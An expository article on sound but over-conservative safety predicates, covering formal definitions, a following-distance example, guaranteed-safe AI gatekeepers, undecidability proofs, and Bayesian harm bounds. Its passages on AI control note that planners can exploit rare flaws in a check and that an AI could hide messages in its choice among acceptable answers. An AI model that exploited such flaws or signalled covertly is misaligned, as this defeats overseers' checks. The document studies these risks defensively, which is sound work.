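# Is a sound but over-conservative safety predicate acceptable as a specification?

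## What is a sound but over-conservative safety predicate?

A safety predicate is a formal yes-or-no test of whether a given behaviour, plan or system state is allowed. Such tests appear in program analysers, which look for errors in software before it runs, in controllers for vehicles and robots, and in proposals for AI systems whose outputs must come with a proof of safety. A predicate is sound if it never accepts unsafe behaviour. Most sound predicates also reject some safe behaviour, and a predicate is over-conservative when these false rejections deprive users of much of what they wanted from the system.

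Researchers disagree on whether an over-conservative predicate can serve as a specification, the formal statement of what a system must satisfy. Many who work in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove properties of software and machines, accept losing some safe behaviour in exchange for soundness. Critics answer that people relax an over-restrictive rule, work around it or switch to a system without it, so the guarantee ends up protecting very little.

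### Definitions

Let X be the set of all behaviours that a system could show. The unsafe set U holds every behaviour that would in fact cause the harm in question. The safe set P holds the rest, so P = X \ U. The accepted set A holds the behaviours that pass the predicate. Then:

- the predicate is sound if A ⊆ P, meaning that nothing unsafe passes;
- it is complete if P ⊆ A, meaning that everything safe passes;
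- its false rejections are the members of P \ A, the safe behaviours that fail.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses the same two inclusions for a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The paper proves that no machine-checkable rulebook can admit every safe program while rejecting every unsafe one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives equivalent definitions in terms of which programs are blocked. A guardrail between an AI agent and a computer is sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones.

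Designers seldom know the unsafe set U exactly, but they can often write down an over-approximation of it, a larger set Û that contains all of U and some safe behaviours. A predicate that accepts exactly the behaviours outside Û is sound, because those behaviours are also outside U. The loss is Û \ U, the set of safe behaviours that the predicate rejects.

Over-approximating the unsafe set is the same as under-approximating the safe set. An over-approximation of the safe set, however, includes unsafe states, so saying that a method "over-approximates" gives no assurance unless we know which set it enlarges. Control engineers often start from the safe set. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026), a paper on problems such as obstacle avoidance, distinguishes the known safe set, whose states have a certificate, from the largest safe set, which contains every state from which some choice of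 controls keeps the system out of danger forever. The known safe set lies inside the largest one, so a controller that stays strictly within the known set gives up every state that is safe but has no certificate.

Program analysers enlarge the set of executions that a program might go through. *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, an introduction to one theory of such analysis, says a false alarm occurs when the enlarged set overlaps the forbidden zone but the real executions do not. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation*, illustrates this with a shopping bill. Four items cost $9.95, $35.85, $24.95 and $4.85, which total $75.60. Rounded up to $10, $40, $30 and $10, they total $90. A shopper with $80 who relies on the rounded total will put back something they could have afforded, but because the prices are always rounded up, they will never be short at the till.

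"Sound" also means different things in neighbouring fields. Smaragdakis (2016) points out that a sound static analysis, done without running the program, catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis, done as the program runs, typically reports only true bugs. This second meaning is completeness as defined above.

A high rate of false rejections is not evidence of soundness. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2018) describes a short program on which the verifier SMACK failed in both directions. The program counted up to 100,000 in a loop, but SMACK replaced that number with 10 to save work. It therefore missed an error that occurred when the counter reached 13 and reported an impossible error at the end of the loop.

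### An example: following distance

Two cars travel at 30 m/s, one behind the other, and the follower needs 1 s to react when the leader brakes. The safety predicate requires a minimum gap between them. Its designers assume that the follower brakes at only 4 m/s² and that the leader may brake at up to 8 m/s².

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from a speed v travels v²/2b before it stops. The follower covers 30 m while its driver reacts and another 30²/(2 × 4) = 112.5 m while it brakes. The leader stops within 30²/(2 × 8) = 56.25 m. The gap has to make up the difference:

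30 + 112.5 − 56.25 = 86.25 m

Suppose now that the follower actually brakes at 7 m/s². Its braking distance falls to about 64 m, so the safe set P consists of all gaps of at least about 38 m. The accepted set A still contains only gaps of at least 86.25 m, so the predicate falsely rejects every safe gap below that. This reduces how much traffic a lane can carry. If each car is 5 m long, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour at the required spacing, but would carry about 2,500 at 38 m.

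Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive a fuller version of this formula for Mobileye. Their version also accounts for the follower accelerating during the reaction time. If the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² for that one second, the required gap in the example grows to 102.75 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof holds only while its assumptions do. If the leader brakes harder than the formula assumes, the cars may crash, and the follower has no way of knowing what brakes the leader has. The follower's own brakes can also break the assumptions. On a wet road where it manages only 3 m/s², it needs 123.75 m, so the 86.25 m rule accepts unsafe gaps. The rule is therefore sound only for following cars that brake at 4 m/s² or better. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a "soundness/usefulness tradeoff"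 in choosing such numbers, and by a sounder model they mean one whose assumptions fail less often. This report uses "sound" more strictly. Once the assumptions are fixed, a rule is either sound or unsound, regardless of how often those assumptions hold.

### The predicate that forbids everything

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also consider letting the leader's assumed braking go to infinity, in which case the formula treats every car in front as if it were standing still. They judge that normal traffic could not flow under such a rule, which requires the follower in the example to keep 142.5 m away. The predicate would still be sound if the designers went further and assumed that the follower's brakes hardly work, but then no gap on any real road would be long enough, and A would be empty.

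At least where doing nothing is harmless, a predicate that forbids everything satisfies A ⊆ P for any P, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Such a predicate is vacuous, and one that allows only a few behaviours nobody needs is vacuous for practical purposes. *Of compiler warnings discussions* (2013), a post on the blog of Frama-C, a tool for checking C programs, gives an example. A sound analyser for out-of-bounds memory accesses has to warn of every one of them. An analyser that prints a warning wherever the program follows a pointer or reads an array meets this requirement and is quick to write, but it is useless.

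When a self-driving car on a motorway has other cars on every side, nothing it does can guarantee that they won't hit it. A rule that forbids the car ever to be in that position amounts, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put it, to "staying in the parking lot".

Soundness alone, then, cannot make a specification acceptable, because the worst possible specification is also sound. Engineers who design these tests tend to add a further requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask that their rules be useful as well as sound. They reject an interpretation of careful driving that lets a car change lanes only if every other car could carry on exactly as before. They consider this interpretation valid, but say that in most societies a car that followed it would block traffic. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) quantifies the further requirement for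 safety filters, which can replace a controller's command with a known safe one. The paper requires a filter to keep a safe future available at every step, and separately to override the controller only when a safe continuation is unlikely to exist. A parameter ε sets the strictness of the second requirement. At ε = 0, the filter overrides the controller only when its command would leave no safe path at all. A filter that always overrides the controller could meet the first requirement but would fail the second.

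### The architecture of guaranteed-safe AI

In AI, the question arises chiefly within guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped under one name. They aim to build AI systems with a quantitative guarantee of safety, whereas current practice relies mostly on testing. The guarantee depends on three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. Given a state and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. It returns a set because the designers may only be able to bound the probabilities. The safety specification assigns a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a collision, to each pairing of an AI policy (a rule for choosing actions) with a world model. The verifier computes or bounds that value, and the system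 qualifies if the value falls within a permitted range. The specification and a fixed range together make up a safety predicate.

The AI proposes an output, which takes effect only if the verifier can show that it meets the specification relative to the world model. A component called the gatekeeper enforces this. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this use of verification as the barrier with older ideas for "boxing" an AI, which restrict the channels through which it can act. They also want monitors that detect signs that the world model is wrong. Switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe, so they add a trusted backup system that can bring the car to a safe state when the main controller has to be disabled.

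The British research agency ARIA took this up as a funding programme, announced in ARIA (2024), to build a gatekeeper AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid. In May 2026, however, the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely and that AI had advanced faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for formal modelling and verification. Ammann still envisages a smaller-scale version of the design, in which automated systems consist of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for how the three behave together.

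### Where the loss comes from

A false rejection in such a system can come from the world model, the verifier or the specification, and each source requires a different fix.

The world model may allow for more than can happen. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the model should cover all relevant future effects of the AI and, where feasible, over-approximate them, because a proof about a wrong model gives little assurance about reality. In their simple illustration, if a model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the guarantee holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent for ε = 0.001 and a hundred steps. Because nobody can model human beings both accurately and legibly, they suggest listing a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe against every one. A list wide enough to include everything people do will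 probably include things nobody does, and the gatekeeper will reject plans that are dangerous only in those cases. The assumption that the follower brakes at 4 m/s² is conservative in the same way, and someone who measures the brakes can recover the 48 m.

A verifier may fail to prove something true. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) surveys tools that try to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a neural network's answer. The faster tools replace exact calculations with bounds. The slack in these bounds accumulates from layer to layer, so the tool may be unable to certify a network that is in fact robust.

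*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) gives a small example. A moving agent must obey a speed limit that rises with its distance from a fixed point. Speed and distance both involve square roots, so the paper replaces them with bounds made of straight-line pieces, rounding speed up and distance down. Every state that breaks the real limit also breaks the substitute limit. The substitute also rejects some states just inside the real limit, but the verifier can handle it.

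Something similar could happen with the two cars. A verifier that cannot reason about how the leader slows down might drop the 56.25 m from the sum and require a gap of 142.5 m. It would then reject a gap of 100 m because it could not prove it safe, even though that gap is safe under the designers' own pessimistic assumptions. Assuming infinite braking also gives 142.5 m, so the size of the required gap does not show which component is responsible. A better proof method would help this verifier, but better data on brakes would not.

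Finally, the specification may exclude safe behaviour on purpose. A road authority might require a flat 100 m because drivers can judge it by roadside posts. It gives up a further 13.75 m to have a rule that people can follow, not because it has made a mistake about the cars or left anything unproved.

Dalrymple and colleagues briefly discuss this option for AI safety specifications when a term such as "harm" is hard to define. One approach, they write, is to look for "conservative" predicates that aim to be "sufficient (but not necessary) for safety". Such a predicate would be sound but would reject some safe systems. Their example is a requirement that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the external world or to find out anything about it. This would rule out a great deal of harm, but also much of what people would want an AI agent to do. They note briefly that such approaches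 bring challenges of their own.

Taken literally, the phrase also fits the vacuous predicate, since a test that nothing can pass is sufficient for safety. The same paper later sketches an application whose specification rules this out, an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The system must reject sequences that could help to make pathogens or toxins, but it must also identify and accept sequences with uses that benefit human health, so a screener that refused every order would fail the specification.

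## Must a sound check reject some safe behaviour?

Better data on brakes and a good enough verifier could remove almost all the false rejections in the two-car example. But no automatic checker, meaning one that works from the program alone without a person's help, can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every computer program. This matters for AI because AI agents often act by writing and running programs, and a gatekeeper then has to judge each program by what it will do.

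### A program that solves a puzzle first

The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Suppose a program D could. Someone could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. G then does the opposite, running forever if D's answer is "stops" and stopping if D's answer is "runs forever". If G receives its own code, it does the opposite of D's answer about G. That answer is therefore wrong, so D cannot exist.

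Pérez-Acle applies this to safety using a construction that Alfonseca and colleagues published in 2021. The argument starts with one forbidden act, such as deleting a database.

1. Take any program M and any input w. Think of M as searching for the solution to a puzzle. It stops if it finds one and searches forever if there is none.
2. Write a new program p that runs M on w internally, with no effect on the outside world, and performs the forbidden act if M stops. A machine can write p without knowing whether M stops.
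3. If M stops, p is unsafe. If M runs forever, p never does anything visible, so it is safe.
4. Give p to a checker that is sound, complete, automatic and certain to finish. It accepts p exactly when M runs forever.
5. The verdict on p therefore answers the halting problem for M and w. The same steps work for every M and w, so the checker would solve the halting problem in general, which is impossible.

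Whether a program is safe can depend on a famous unsolved problem. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and it was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A program that goes through the even numbers and performs the forbidden act at the first exception is safe exactly if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran this program for up to a million steps, and it passed a test that checks only for the forbidden act every time. The same test caught a program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, which performed the forbidden act at step 1,001.

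A program that nobody can certify today may become certifiable later. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) designed a Turing machine, an abstract computer, that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Until recently, no gatekeeper could have accepted a program that ran this machine and then performed the forbidden act. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a general form of the hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the result the next day, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked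 in Lean*. A gatekeeper could now accept the program if it also had a proof that the machine searches for counterexamples to the hypothesis.

Other safe programs cannot be proved safe within a fixed set of axioms. Yedidia and Aaronson also built a machine with 7,910 internal states that presumably runs forever, but ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that it does if ZFC is consistent. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026), the newsletter of an online collaboration on very small machines, reports a much smaller example, a 493-state machine that never halts but whose behaviour even a stronger system than ZFC cannot settle. A gatekeeper that accepts only proofs from such a system has to reject a program that runs this machine and then performs the forbidden act, although the program would never reach that act.

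### Which rules a check can enforce in advance

The argument is closely related to Rice's theorem (1953). *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states the theorem for properties of what a program computes. Unless every program has the property or none does, no algorithm can decide in all cases which programs have it. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. A checker can easily decide whether the code contains the instruction for the forbidden act. Rejecting every program that contains it is sound but incomplete, because this also rejects safe programs in which the instruction is in a branch that never runs.

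*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that checks that accept or reject a program in finite time, before it runs, can enforce exactly the decidable security policies, those for which some algorithm always reaches the right answer. "The program stops within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so a checker can try every input of that length. "The program never writes to the disk's boot sector" is undecidable because determining that a program will never do something prohibited amounts to solving the halting problem.

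A check made in advance can still prevent every violation of an undecidable policy, but only by enforcing a stricter one. For the policy that a program must eventually stop, Hamlen and colleagues suggest accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps. This stricter policy is sound, but it falsely rejects every program that stops after more than 100 steps.

For some policies, watching the program as it runs avoids this loss. An execution monitor lets every program start and steps in only when a prohibited event is about to happen, so a program that never attempts one runs to the end. Hamlen and colleagues point out that monitors usually slow programs down, and that a monitor that steps in late may have to undo half-finished work. The method also requires an event that the monitor can block at the last moment, such as a disk write. It doesn't work for a collision, because by the time one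 is about to happen the brakes can no longer prevent it.

### A false rejection from simple arithmetic

Undecidability is not the only source of false rejections, as a small example from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, makes clear. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1. A program computes

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂.

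Interval analysis records only the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. It gives y₁ the range [0, 2] and y₂ the range [−1, 1]. Adding these puts z in [−1, 3]. But z = 2x₁, so z always lies in [0, 2].

Suppose the safety predicate requires z to be at most 2.5. The program always complies, but an interval-based checker rejects it because its upper bound for z is 3. For z to reach 3, y₁ would have to be 2, which requires x₂ = 1, and y₂ would have to be 1, which requires x₂ = 0. The checker doesn't detect this contradiction because it tracks only the ranges of y₁ and y₂, not their dependence on the same inputs.

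The question in this example is decidable. The check rejects safe behaviour because it uses a method that needs less computation, and a more exact method would accept it. Yang and colleagues recover the exact range by carrying the formulas along with the intervals. Another method, which describes sets of values by systems of linear inequalities, also handles such sums exactly. But the computation it needs can grow exponentially when negative numbers are replaced by zero, a common step in neural networks, and Yang and colleagues consider it impractical for large networks.

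### What finite evidence can confirm

No checker can combine all four properties, but guaranteed termination seems the least harmful to give up. A gatekeeper could search without a time limit for evidence that a program is safe, or the AI could supply the evidence along with the program. Pérez-Acle's main result is that a sound checker would still not be complete.

The paper models the gatekeeper's rules as a rulebook in which every entry has a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. A certificate can be any length and take any amount of time to find. Every violation has a certificate, which is the number of steps after which the program performs the forbidden act. The gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps in isolation.

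No sound system of checkable certificates covers every safe program. If one did, the puzzle program p, which is safe exactly when M runs forever, would have a certificate whenever M runs forever. Searching for that certificate while running M would then always reveal whether M halts, which would solve the halting problem. A sound rulebook therefore always leaves out some safe programs. It must leave out infinitely many, because if only finitely many were missing, a designer could complete the rulebook by adding them by name.

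Other requirements are even harder to certify. Suppose a program knows a secret and must publish the same report whatever the secret is. Two runs with different secrets may agree so far but differ later, so their agreement doesn't prove that the program meets the requirement. If one run has published less than the other, it may only be slower, so finite evidence cannot always prove a leak either. Finite evidence also cannot settle whether a program eventually answers every request, because the program may still answer a pending request or fail to answer a future one.

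Pérez-Acle traces all of these failures to one condition. Evidence can confirm a category of visible behaviour only if a finite record of events is enough to place a program in it, whatever the program does later. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" meets this condition, but "never deletes the database" does not, because the program could still delete it later. Randomising the checker makes no difference, since any randomised checker that is right at least two-thirds of the time on every program can be turned into a deterministic one that is always right.

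### A safe program that the rulebook omits

Pérez-Acle also shows how to write one of the missing programs for any sound rulebook of permitted programs whose verifier, the code that checks certificates, is n bits long. The program, q, goes through the possible certificates one by one, testing whether the verifier accepts each as proof that q is safe. If q finds such a certificate, it performs the forbidden act. Otherwise it keeps searching. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that q can have the access to its own code that this requires.

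If the rulebook certified q, q would find the certificate and perform the forbidden act, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies q, which means the search never succeeds and q is safe. The program q is n bits long, plus a fixed amount for the search. Adding q to the rulebook does not make the rulebook complete, because the enlarged rulebook fails to certify another safe program.

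Pérez-Acle tested the construction by building q for four simple sound checkers, each with 64 to 409 characters of code. The fixed part added fewer than 950 characters each time. None of the checkers certified its q, and no q performed the forbidden act in 100,000 steps.

This complaint about conservatism is weaker than it sounds, because the omitted program does no useful work and a user loses nothing when the gatekeeper refuses to run it. An adversary gains nothing from it either, since writing programs to confuse a sound gatekeeper can produce more false rejections but cannot get an unsafe program accepted.

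### Time limits and finite machines

Real systems limit how long programs run. If the rule concerns only the first T steps, a gatekeeper can decide every case exactly by running the program in isolation for T steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and always be much faster than running the program for T steps.

The proof uses another program designed to contradict its checker. The program runs the checker on its own code, performs the forbidden act if the verdict is "allowed", and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". Any verdict that leaves the program enough time to act is therefore wrong. A checker that is always correct must use nearly the whole time limit on this program, apart from constant factors. A faster checker must sometimes return a wrong verdict or none at all, and a gatekeeper that must stay sound has to treat "no verdict" as a rejection.

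Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers against programs of this kind, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time, and the other seven were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the limit, one that scanned the code for the forbidden instruction and one that flipped a coin.

The same reasoning applies to machines with finite memory. A program with m bits of memory, including the bits that store its position in the code, has at most 2ᵐ states. If it has not performed the forbidden act after 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will loop forever without performing it. Its safety is therefore decidable, but in the worst case the check takes a number of steps proportional to 2ᵐ. For 64 bits of memory, 2⁶⁴ steps would take about 585 years at a billion steps a second.

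These are worst cases, and many restricted problems are far easier. Monniaux (2008), in *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, argues against the belief that computer arithmetic with rounding errors is too intricate for sound analysis. He cites ASTRÉE, an analyser for a restricted form of C, as evidence that sound analysis is practical for at least some kinds of software.

### How large is the loss?

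The theorems show that the set of false rejections, P \ A, is never empty when a checker must handle arbitrary programs. They do not determine whether the set contains any programs that people want, or what share of the safe programs it makes up. That share can be tiny even if the set is infinite.

One set of Pérez-Acle's simulations covers every machine of a simple kind with three, four or five states. Of the 2,744 machines with three states, 1,850 are safe. The simplest sound test accepts a machine only if the forbidden act appears nowhere in it. It accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. For keeping a secret, the equivalent test forbids publishing anything, and its acceptance rate fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. A standard algorithm can classify all of these machines exactly, so the tests reject safe machines only because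 they are crude.

Better methods had much more success with very short programs. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language. Sound methods certified 98.2 per cent of them for safety and made no errors. Running each of these programs for eight steps was enough to classify it exactly, because every unsafe program performed the forbidden act by step 6. The sound methods again did worse on secrets, certifying only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose status was known.

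A third experiment drew 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Stopping the test after eight steps missed none of the unsafe 4-instruction programs, but it missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs. A test of 128 steps or more missed none at any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty is "adversarial, not typical". That is fair for random programs, but people do not ask AI systems for random programs. The 1.6 per cent also measures only how rare unsafe programs were in this sample, not how many safe, useful programs a sound gatekeeper would reject.

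Work on the halting problem shows a similar pattern, in which hard cases turn up in very small programs but careful work can reduce them to a short list. *Determination of the Fifth Busy Beaver Value* reports an enumeration of 181,385,789 five-state Turing machines, with a computer-checked proof of whether each one halts. With six states, 608 machines were still undecided on 30 October 2026, according to bbchallenge, counting machines that behave alike as one. One of them, Antihydra, appears to need new mathematics.

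Gumbau Mezquita concludes, much more pessimistically, that an AI system cannot be both fully general and verifiably safe over time, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The theorem rules out a verifier that works for every possible system, but a developer needs only one that works for the system at hand, and can design that system to be easier to verify. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be verified at a given moment, though doing so may be impractical. A gatekeeper could also require a new proof for each modified version and reject any version without one. This would block some safe upgrades, and whether that was tolerable would depend on which ones.

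The answer also depends on what the AI submits for checking. Pérez-Acle's impossibility results apply if the AI can submit programs in a fully general language with no limit on running time, the rule concerns what those programs do rather than how their code reads, and every acceptance requires machine-checkable evidence. An AI that writes arbitrary software meets the first condition, but one that submits a list of numbers setting tomorrow's output for each power station on a grid does not. An exact check may be possible for such a list if the operator has enough computing power. Even for arbitrary software, a gatekeeper can be adequate without accepting every safe program, provided it accepts the ones its users need.

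## Why do formal-methods researchers accept over-approximation?

Researchers who want formal guarantees for AI prefer a sound check, even though one that makes a few errors in each direction would often allow more useful behaviour. Their main reason is that an AI planner searches for the highest-scoring option, and a large search can find errors in the check that are too rare to appear in ordinary use.

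### Search finds rare errors

Suppose a planner considers ten million plans, and the safety predicate wrongly accepts one in a million. The planner could then choose any of about ten harmful plans. If the predicate accepts nearly all the other plans, an accepted plan drawn at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

A planner takes the plan with the highest score, so its risk of taking a harmful one depends on how score and harm are related. If they are unrelated, the risk is still one in a million. But a harmful plan may score well because of what makes it harmful, such as skipping a precaution to save time. If each harmful plan is a thousand times as likely as a safe one to score highest, the risk rises to about one in a thousand, and if it is a million times as likely, the risk rises to one in two.

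The number of plans a planner considers also matters. One that considers only ten thousand has a 99 per cent chance of encountering none of the predicate's errors, so a predicate that worked well with a weak planner may fail with one that searches many more. Testing has a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit any remaining flaws in systems that nobody has proved safe.

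If the predicate is sound, the planner can't find a harmful plan that passes it, however long it searches. Rejecting safe plans may also lower the quality of the chosen plan less than the number of rejections suggests. If the predicate rejects 99 per cent of ten million safe plans, the planner still has about 100,000 to choose from. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of ten million plans scores 99.99999 on average and the best of 100,000 scores 99.999. The loss is much larger if a handful of plans are far better than all the others and the predicate rejects those, so false rejections matter little only when good plans have close substitutes.

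Ammann would sometimes make the check even stricter. An AI could pass on a hidden message by choosing among acceptable answers, even if each one is harmless. For example, a choice among 1,024 acceptable plans can carry 10 bits. If the gatekeeper also requires a proof that the answer is the only correct one, the AI can either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical tasks have more than one good answer and would fail this test, but Ammann also suggests a looser version that limits how much information the choice can carry.

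### Models that are accurate but inexact

No world model matches the world exactly, but Ammann argued in 2025 that it doesn't have to. A model may only put an upper limit on a machine's temperature, such as 50 degrees. That limit can be correct even if nobody knows how the machine will heat up from minute to minute, and if damage starts at 60 degrees, it is enough to prove the machine safe.

Such a model uses ordinary probabilities where the designers know the odds and otherwise lists the possibilities without assigning odds, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. Imprecise probability combines the two approaches by using sets of distributions, like those that the world model in guaranteed-safe AI returns. A plan passes only if it is safe enough under every distribution in the set.

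Dalrymple and colleagues mention a case that shows the drawback of over-approximation. A car detects obstacles with two sensors, each of which misses at most one obstacle in a thousand. If the sensors fail independently, both miss the same obstacle at most once in a million. But the designers may not know whether the failures are independent, since fog might blind both sensors at once. Without assuming independence, they can prove only that both sensors miss the same obstacle at most once in a thousand. If the specification requires at most one in 100,000, the gatekeeper rejects a car that may well be safe. The designers could get it accepted by assuming independence, but then the proof would not hold if fog blinded both sensors.

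Some models that work well in practice do not meet this standard. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the robot's designers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody has certified how far the springs can depart from real rubber, so a proof based on them would not be sound. Ammann proposes a runtime monitor that can switch to a backup controller.

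### A test that does not define harm

Ammann uses DNA synthesis machines as an example of where a crude condition can stand in for a definition of harm. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubted that anyone could prove such a machine safe, because predicting what a sequence does to people would take years-long simulations of entire human bodies, each with an estimated 36 trillion cells.

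Ammann replies that this much detail is necessary only for an exact prediction, such as how often an infected person will cough. To show that a virus cannot infect people at all, a checker could proceed as follows:

1. List every protein that the virus's genes encode.
2. List every protein on the outer membrane of human cells.
3. For each pair, model how the two interact within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, and work out whether the viral protein could help the virus to enter the cell.
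4. Accept the sequence only if no pair allows entry.

The unsafe set U consists of sequences for viruses that infect people. The over-approximation Û consists of all sequences with a protein that could enable entry into a human cell. Checking a virus with 10 proteins against a cell surface with 2,000 would require 20,000 small simulations, one for each pair of proteins, instead of a single enormous one. Û also contains some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, so the predicate rejects them.

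Ammann proposes a way to recover some of this loss. Laboratories would develop an antibody against each protein that could let a virus in, and keep the designs in a database so that clinics could produce the antibodies. The synthesis machine would then block only sequences for which no antibody is possible, while a network monitored the environment for the other sequences. Ammann concedes that this is beyond current capabilities.

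Even a perfect version of the four-step check would be sound only for the harm it addresses. A toxin can injure people without any virus entering a cell, and a virus that is harmless to people may kill crops. A virus that cannot enter human cells today might gain that ability by mutation. To guard against these harms, a synthesis company would need more predicates, each with its own false rejections.

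Under Omohundro's proposal for the same machines, a biosafety board draws up a list of permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper refuses everything else. The check is a lookup that involves no biology, so the proof only has to show that no AI can get the machine to make a sequence that isn't on the list. This is far more restrictive than Ammann's test. A new enzyme that has nothing to do with cell entry would pass Ammann's test, but under Omohundro's proposal its designer would have to wait for the board to approve it. The list would also be unsound if the board misjudged a dangerous sequence as safe.

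A list of forbidden sequences would inconvenience researchers less but also protect them less. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* proves that no finite blacklist of computer programs is sound, because infinitely many programs do the dangerous thing and a finite list misses some of them. There are finitely many DNA sequences of limited length, but there are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 200 bases, too many to examine. A list of permitted sequences avoids this problem because any unexamined sequence stays forbidden.

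### The price of a cautious bound

In many settings nobody can write down a condition like Ammann's, so a gatekeeper has to learn from data which actions are dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out how such a gatekeeper could err on the safe side, and measured how much this reduced the agent's performance in a simple game.

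Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its forecasts of harm, the majority can outweigh the member who is right. If it always adopts the most alarming forecast, it never underestimates the risk, but a single alarmist can block every action. They therefore keep only the theories that remain plausible given the data, and use the most alarming forecast among those.

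A number α between 0 and 1 determines which theories stay. The gatekeeper ranks the theories by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Forecast risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% |
| B | 8% | 5% |
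| C | 2% | 60% |

The probability-weighted average forecast is 2.5 per cent. With α = 0.05, theory C drops out and the cautious estimate is 5 per cent. With α = 0.01, theory C stays and the cautious estimate rises to 60 per cent. A gatekeeper that rejects any action with a risk above 10 per cent would therefore forbid this one only if it used the cautious estimate with α = 0.01.

The guarantee requires a small α. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never excluded, so the cautious estimate is never below the real risk. Their game has 1,024 equally likely settings, so for 95 per cent confidence α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With a million equally likely theories, it would have to be below 0.00000005. When the designers know less at the outset, less plausible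 theories can therefore block an action.

The game is a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, and its average payout is the number of its "on" features that appear in a hidden list. The player sees the features but must infer the list from noisy payouts. The machine explodes and the game ends if a payout exceeds a limit, which is set at roughly the average payout one would expect from the best arm. Otherwise the game ends after 25 pulls. The limit makes the most rewarding arms the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues intend this to model situations where profit conflicts with safety. A planner's search is also most likely to end in harm in these situations.

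They ran 10,000 games with each gatekeeper. When α was close to 0, the gatekeeper rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. Raising the permitted risk made little difference, because the gatekeeper overestimated the risk of most arms. When α was close to 1, it rejected few arms and explosions were frequent. The extra risk brought more reward until the permitted risk reached 10 per cent per pull, when games began to end too early for the player to benefit. With values of α in between, the gatekeeper performed much like one that averaged the forecasts, sometimes slightly better or worse.

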